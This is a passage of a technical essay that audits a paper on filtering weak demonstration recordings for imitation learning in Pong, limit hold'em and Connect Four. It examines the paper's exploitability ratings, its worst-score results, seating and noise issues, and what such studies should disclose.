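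A comparison between two policies is fair only if the tester tries equally hard to beat both. Otherwise the less-tested policy will tend to look safer. Each policy should face the same number of exploiter training runs, with the same length and starting point. Even then, the tests may not be equally strong. An exploiter that starts from a clone may have an advantage against policies that play like that clone, and a value network may be accurate for one policy but not another, as in the Diplomacy tests. Using more than one kind of search reduces the chance that a policy looks robust only because it resists one method.

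The tester can also play every exploiter against every policy. With four policies and one exploiter for each, this gives 16 match-ups instead of four. The extra matches require no training, and apart from sampling error, each policy's lower bound can only rise or stay the same. They are worth playing because, in the Diplomacy results, a program built for other purposes beat the clone by a larger margin than an exploiter designed to beat it did.

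For the same reason, the tester should be careful about adding exploiters to a fixed opponent set. If the set includes an exploiter trained against policy A but none trained against policy B, A will probably get the lower worst score even if B is just as exploitable. It is safer to report the worst score over the original set separately from the exploiters' results, and to release the exploiters so that others can run them against later policies.

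## Auditing a published set of worst scores

Lei and colleagues' AAAI paper is a good one to audit because it reports 36 worst scores and most of the set-up behind them. The team wanted to learn a strong policy from recordings of players of mixed ability, without knowing who had played which game. Their method, STRIL (Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning), rates every recording, discards those that look weak and runs an ordinary imitation algorithm on the rest. They present the worst scores as evidence that the method works.

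### Games, players and algorithms

| | Pong | Limit hold'em | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Recordings | 64,000 | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Steps per recording | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Available actions | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In this version of Pong, each player moves a paddle up or down and loses by missing the ball. All the demonstrators are programs saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. For Pong and Connect Four, the team trained them against sampled versions of themselves. For hold'em, the team used neural fictitious self-play, in which a program repeatedly learns to beat an average of past strategies.

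The demonstrators then played one another in every combination. The totals in the table match 1,000 recordings for each ordered pair, including each player against itself. (The appendix gives 10,000 per pair, which would make the totals ten times larger.)

The team tested three imitation algorithms: behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn and ILEED. IQ-Learn infers from the recordings how valuable each action is and acts on those values. ILEED estimates how skilled each demonstrator is and treats play that is close to random as a sign of low skill. The team ran every algorithm for the same number of training updates, regardless of how much data the filter left.

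Each clone then played 2,000 games against the demonstrators it had learned from, and the team trained and tested everything three times.

### How the filters work

The recordings don't name the players, so STRIL first identifies which recordings show similar play. It trains a recurrent network to predict each action from what the player has seen and done so far. The network also receives a short list of numbers for each recording, eight in Pong and two in the other games, which stays fixed throughout the recording. Training adjusts these numbers together with the network's weights, so the numbers come to describe what is distinctive about that player's choices. In Pong, each demonstrator's recordings formed a separate cluster, even though the network was trained without player labels.

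The first rating, the randomness indicator (RI), adds up the entropy of the network's predictions over a recording:

RI = Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is zero when the player's next action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The filter keeps the recordings with the lowest RI, on the assumption that better players act less randomly, so it needs no information about who won.

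The second rating, the exploited level (EL), does use results. For a recording of a player with policy π, it is the average loss against those opponents σ who at least break even:

EL = E[ −v(π, σ) | v(π, σ) ≤ 0 ]

The team assumed that it knew the results of only 5% of the recordings, or 3,200 in Pong. A small network learns to predict losses from the numbers that describe each recording, then estimates EL for all the recordings. (The published training formula uses recordings with a reward of zero or more, which would teach the network about wins. The overview diagram shows the negative of the reward as the target, so the formula probably has a sign error.)

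With either rating, the developer chooses a fraction p and keeps that share of the recordings, starting with the lowest-rated. At p = 0.1, the Pong clone learns from 6,400 recordings instead of 64,000.

### A mean of losses is not a minimum

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the two ratings differ from exploitability. In the table, RI is given per round, and the two EL columns are based on different assumptions about the opponents in the data.

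| Player | Exploitability | RI | EL, constant rock, paper and scissors equally common | EL, all mixtures equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper-heavy policy | 2/3 | 0.64 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Constant rock | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

RI gets the order exactly backwards, rating the equilibrium policy worst and constant rock best. The team knows about this problem. It criticises ILEED for making the same assumption and lists predictable but poor players as a limitation of RI.

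EL ranks the policies correctly when every mixture is equally likely, but not when the opponents are the three constant players. EL excludes constant rock's wins over scissors and averages its draws with rock and its losses to paper, which halves the loss. The paper-heavy policy loses only to scissors, and EL counts that loss in full. EL therefore makes constant rock look safer, although its worst score is −1 and the paper-heavy policy's is −2/3.

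Adding an opponent can also lower a policy's EL, although it can't improve the policy's minimum score. If the data include games between the paper-heavy policy and a copy of itself, which average zero, the policy's EL falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Lei and colleagues considered using the largest loss among similar recordings, which would be closer to exploitability, but rejected it because it throws away most of the data and gives unstable estimates. They argue for the mean because EL is proportional to exploitability in a simple model where opponents are spread evenly over all mixtures and each player loses to at most one pure strategy. Seven or eight saved programs aren't spread evenly over all mixtures, so the proportionality is only an assumption for the real data.

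The appendix also gives the wrong EL for the paper-heavy policy in this model, 1/6 instead of 2/9. The opponents who beat or draw with this policy form a triangle, and the policy's loss rises evenly from 0 at two corners to 2/3 at the third. Its average loss over the triangle is the average of the losses at the corners, (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3 = 2/9. The error comes from using the height of a pyramid's centre of mass instead of its average height. For n pure strategies the factor is 1/n, not 1/(n + 1), so EL is still proportional to exploitability and the argument holds.

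A more practical difficulty is that the definition uses expected scores, while a recording contains an actual result. If each Pong recording held a single game worth +1 or −1, every lost recording would show a loss of exactly 1, and EL would be 1 for every player. Each recording presumably contains several games, which would fit Connect Four, where a recording has 200 steps and a game has at most 42 moves. In hold'em, luck also affects EL. If two players break even but one plays for bigger pots, that player's losing recordings show bigger losses, so its EL is higher.

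The ratings still worked fairly well on the actual demonstrators. The team reports that both ratings put the seven hold'em players in the right order, while the raw results did not.

### The published scores

The table gives the worst scores with the ± figures as published. "Best" means that the clone learned only from the strongest demonstrator, which a developer could arrange only by knowing who played each game. The team calls this demonstrator "dominant" because it did best against the others, not in the game-theoretic sense of an earlier section.

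| Game | Algorithm | All data | EL filter | RI filter | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Behaviour cloning | −0.832 ± 0.011 | −0.343 ± 0.036 | −0.613 ± 0.052 | −0.044 ± 0.033 |
| Pong | IQ-Learn | −0.804 ± 0.044 | −0.254 ± 0.063 | −0.601 ± 0.008 | −0.009 ± 0.013 |
| Pong | ILEED | −0.711 ± 0.070 | −0.458 ± 0.118 | −0.607 ± 0.058 | −0.031 ± 0.016 |
| Hold'em | Behaviour cloning | −1.255 ± 0.123 | 0.662 ± 0.011 | 0.532 ± 0.052 | 0.464 ± 0.103 |
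| Hold'em | IQ-Learn | −3.652 ± 0.428 | 0.618 ± 0.027 | 0.667 ± 0.097 | 0.640 ± 0.061 |
| Hold'em | ILEED | −0.411 ± 0.150 | 0.494 ± 0.065 | 0.654 ± 0.033 | 0.487 ± 0.058 |
| Connect Four | Behaviour cloning | −0.353 ± 0.119 | 0.471 ± 0.082 | 0.255 ± 0.080 | 0.407 ± 0.053 |
| Connect Four | IQ-Learn | −0.246 ± 0.138 | 0.332 ± 0.035 | 0.117 ± 0.131 | 0.393 ± 0.047 |
| Connect Four | ILEED | 0.250 ± 0.034 | 0.203 ± 0.060 | 0.267 ± 0.081 | 0.005 ± 0.219 |

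For behaviour cloning, the EL filter raised the worst score from −0.832 to −0.343 in Pong, from −1.255 to 0.662 in hold'em and from −0.353 to 0.471 in Connect Four. The Pong clone's win rate against its toughest demonstrator rose from about 8% to about 33%, which is a big improvement but still means it loses most of those games.

The unfiltered IQ-Learn clone did very badly in hold'em. Folding every hand loses at most 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. The clone lost nearly five times that if the scores are in big blinds, and more than twice that if they are in chips and the big blind is 2 chips. Part of the hold'em improvement is therefore recovery from a very poor starting point.

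Filtering didn't help ILEED in Connect Four. The RI filter changed its score by +0.017 and the EL filter by −0.047, both well within the noise. According to the team, the stronger Connect Four demonstrators are less random, as ILEED assumes, so filtering only removes useful recordings.

That assumption fits Pong much less well. The demonstrators rank 5, 8, 6, 4, 7, 3, 2, 1 from least to most random, and 8, 4, 7, 3, 6, 5, 2, 1 from strongest to weakest. The rank correlation is only 0.5, and player 5, the least random, loses heavily to players 6, 7 and 8. This is probably why the RI filter achieved less than half of the EL filter's gain for behaviour cloning in Pong. However, the team calculated each player's randomness from only five recordings, so the exact randomness order may not be reliable.

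The "Best" column shows how much room for improvement remains. For behaviour cloning in Pong, the EL filter closed about 62% of the gap between using all the data and copying only the strongest player. In hold'em and Connect Four, it closed the whole gap and scored slightly higher than copying the strongest player, though not by a clear margin.

### What the positive scores prove

Nineteen of the 36 scores are positive. By the earlier sign check, a positive worst score in a symmetric game proves that the opponent set contains no best response to the clone. That conclusion depends on how players were seated in the test games, which Lei and colleagues don't describe.

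With perfect play, the dealer in hold'em wins about 0.09 big blinds per hand. The lowest positive hold'em score, 0.464, is far higher in either unit, so a best response would have held the clone to a lower score even if the clone was the dealer in every hand. Provided the team's software follows the standard betting rules, none of the seven demonstrators is a best response to any of the filtered hold'em clones.

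For Connect Four, the answer does depend on the seating. PettingZoo, the library of game environments the team cites for this game, always gives the first move to the agent named player_0, so the clone will have the same seat in every game unless the tester swaps the players. The table shows what the two behaviour cloning scores would mean in each case.

| Clone's seat | Game value | Lower bound on exploitability from −0.353 | From +0.471 | Does +0.471 prove that a best response is missing? |
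|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | +1 | 1.353 | 0.529 | No |
| Half the games in each | 0 | 0.353 | none | Yes |
| Always second | −1 | none | none | Yes |

If the clone always moved first, its +0.471 would be a mediocre result in a position that a perfect player always wins.

The "Best" column gives some reason to suspect that the test wasn't balanced. Each clone in that column learned from one demonstrator, which was also one of its opponents, so a perfect copy couldn't have a positive worst score in a balanced test. The Pong clones had worst scores just below zero, as expected. But the behaviour clone of the best Connect Four player had a worst score of 0.407, so it beat its own demonstrator by at least that much.

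Always moving first could explain this. Alternatively, the clones may have always played their most probable action while the demonstrators sampled theirs, so the clones made fewer accidental errors. That difference could also explain the hold'em result, where the dealer's advantage looks too small. It seems unlikely that copying errors happened to improve play by this much in two games. The team could settle this by publishing the seating and the rule for choosing actions, or by having each clone play a copy of itself under the same conditions.

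In Connect Four, if a player chooses a full column, PettingZoo ends the game and gives that player −1 and the other player 0, so games that end this way aren't zero-sum. The library supplies a list of legal moves that prevents this, but only if the player's program uses it. Without it, some of the unfiltered clones' losses could come from illegal moves, and those losses would be little evidence of whether an opponent can outplay them.

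### Which differences exceed the noise

Random variation between games is too small to explain the main results in Pong and Connect Four. Over 2,000 games, a win-loss average has a standard error of at most 0.022, and taking the lowest of eight such averages biases the result by about −0.03 at most. The gains for behaviour cloning are much larger, at 0.49 and 0.82.

Variation between training runs is larger. The team doesn't specify what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations over the three runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the methods' ± figures. For behaviour cloning in Connect Four this is 0.083, so the gain of 0.824 from the EL filter is about ten standard errors. With only three runs per method, a cautious test requires 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

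Seven of the EL filter's nine comparisons with the full data pass this test. The two that fail are ILEED in Connect Four and ILEED in Pong, where the gain of 0.253 is only 3.2 standard errors. If the ± figures are themselves standard errors, IQ-Learn in Connect Four also narrowly fails.

The evidence that EL is a better filter than RI is much weaker. EL's advantage is clear only for behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn in Pong. Three of the other seven comparisons favour RI, though none of them clearly.

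Some of the ± figures are also smaller than they should be, given the randomness of the cards. With a typical standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, each hold'em average has a standard error of about 0.11. The score of 0.662 ± 0.011 is therefore much less precise than it looks. Three runs can agree closely by chance, and it isn't surprising that this happened for one of the twelve hold'em entries in the table.

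The team also doesn't say whether it found each clone's worst score before or after averaging over the three runs. Averaging first could have produced higher figures.

### What the filter learned from the test opponents

The team searched for a suitable fraction p for each algorithm and game. It doesn't mention using separate opponents or games for this search, so it may well have picked p using the same worst score it then published. The unfiltered method has no p to adjust, so it had only one chance at a good score, while the filters had several.

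Suppose that five values of p are equally good and that worst scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 0.046, and the best of five such averages is expected to be about 0.05 too high. This error is negligible next to a gain of 0.82, but it is about as large as the 0.064 by which the EL filter beat the "Best" clone in Connect Four, so that comparison shows very little.

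The sensitivity analysis is more reassuring. For behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, filtered clones beat unfiltered ones in every case the team tried, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of p. With the EL filter, scores generally rose as p fell to 0.1, then often dropped at 0.05, when too few recordings were left. The best p for RI varied between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the game.

The search also requires games against the demonstrators, which a developer who has only recordings can't arrange. The team suggests a fairly small p for an unfamiliar data set. Publishing scores for every game with p fixed in advance at 0.1 would test this advice directly and avoid the selection problem.

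The EL filter is also connected to the test through its reward labels, which come from games among the same demonstrators who serve as test opponents. The filter therefore keeps recordings of players who lose little to these opponents, and the test measures how little the clone loses to them. The clone still has to learn to play well from the remaining recordings, so the test isn't circular. But the filter would probably look less effective against opponents whose results it had never used.

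RI provides a partial check because it uses no results except any used to choose p. For behaviour cloning, the RI filter achieved 93% of the EL filter's gain in hold'em, 74% in Connect Four and 45% in Pong. Most of the gain in hold'em and Connect Four therefore doesn't require the opponents' results. More of it may depend on them in Pong, where EL has its clearest advantage.

### The 2024 version

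Lei and colleagues posted an earlier version of the method, called ELA (Exploited Level Augmentation), as a preprint in February 2024. They illustrated the ratings with rock-paper-scissors and tested trained policies in Pong and hold'em. The hold'em set had only three demonstrators (two experts and a novice). Each match lasted 500 games, which in hold'em doubles the standard error of each average to about 0.22 big blinds. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because the opponents differ.

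The preprint called its measure "exploitability supported on the demonstrator set". This is the worst score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The qualifier is accurate but easy to drop, and Lei and colleagues labelled their chart's axis simply "Exploitability" in a short conference version from the same year. The hold'em axis runs well below zero. True exploitability can't be negative, so any bar below zero shows that the demonstrators don't include a best response. The 2025 paper's term, "worst score", is much less likely to mislead.

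The earlier version included two useful comparisons that the later one lacks. One was with a simpler filter that keeps only the winning recordings. That filter helped some algorithms and hurt others, and the EL filter did better throughout. The comparison matters because most developers would try the simpler filter first, although it requires the result of every recording, while EL requires the results of only 5%.

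The other was a tournament among the trained policies, in which the EL filter again improved all three algorithms (behaviour cloning and two forms of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards). This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the demonstrators. However, these policies all learned from the same recordings and probably share many weaknesses. The preprint is also not an independent replication, because the two versions come from largely the same team.

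### Which claims survive

The study's main practical claim holds up. Filtering out weak recordings makes behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn much harder for these demonstrators to beat in all three games, and it also helps ILEED in hold'em. The differences are too large to come from luck or the choice of p. Unequal seating wouldn't explain them either, as long as the filtered and unfiltered clones had the same seats.

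The claim that filtering matches copying the best demonstrator is reasonable for hold'em, mostly reasonable for Connect Four, and false for Pong. Outside Pong, three training runs are too few to support the claim that EL is the better filter. Ten runs per method, with fresh games against each clone's worst opponent, would help a good deal.

The scores don't establish that the filtered clones are less exploitable. In Pong, the behaviour clone with the EL filter has an exploitability of at least about 0.3, but nobody has shown that its true exploitability is lower than the unfiltered clone's. In hold'em, the positive scores give no lower bound, and in Connect Four, the bound depends on the seating.

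Filtering might even make a clone easier to exploit. A clone that learns from a tenth of the recordings, mostly by one or two players, is trained on fewer situations. It may do well against the demonstrators, who tend to stay in familiar positions, but badly against an opponent who leaves those positions. In an earlier example, removing one player's rounds made a rock-paper-scissors clone exploitable, and something similar could happen here.

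The easiest test of this is to use the clones as opponents for one another. Three algorithms, four data sets and three repeats give 36 clones per game, so the team has plenty of opponents without training more. It could also keep some demonstrators out of the recordings and test against them. In Pong, for instance, it could use four demonstrators to calculate EL and choose p, then test against the other four.

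The most informative test would be to train exploiters against the filtered and unfiltered clones with the same budget. For Connect Four, a solver-guided opponent like the one Viano and colleagues built would be enough. If the filtered clones still did better, the case for filtering would be much stronger. If both lost nearly every game, filtering would still be useful against opponents like the demonstrators, but developers couldn't rely on it against anyone who studies the clone.

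### What to disclose

Most of the open questions about this study concern details that would take a few lines to publish. Anyone who reports a worst score should disclose:

- who the opponents are, how they were made and whether the policy learned from their games
- the policy's score against every opponent, in wins, draws and losses or in stated units
- how often the policy played in each seat, and the game value for each seat if anyone knows it
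- whether the policy and its opponents sample their actions or always play the most probable one
- the number of games per opponent, and whether the final score comes from fresh games
- the number of training runs, what the ± figures mean and whether the minimum came before or after averaging
- every setting, threshold or reward label that came from games against the test opponents
- any search for stronger opponents, including its budget and its failures
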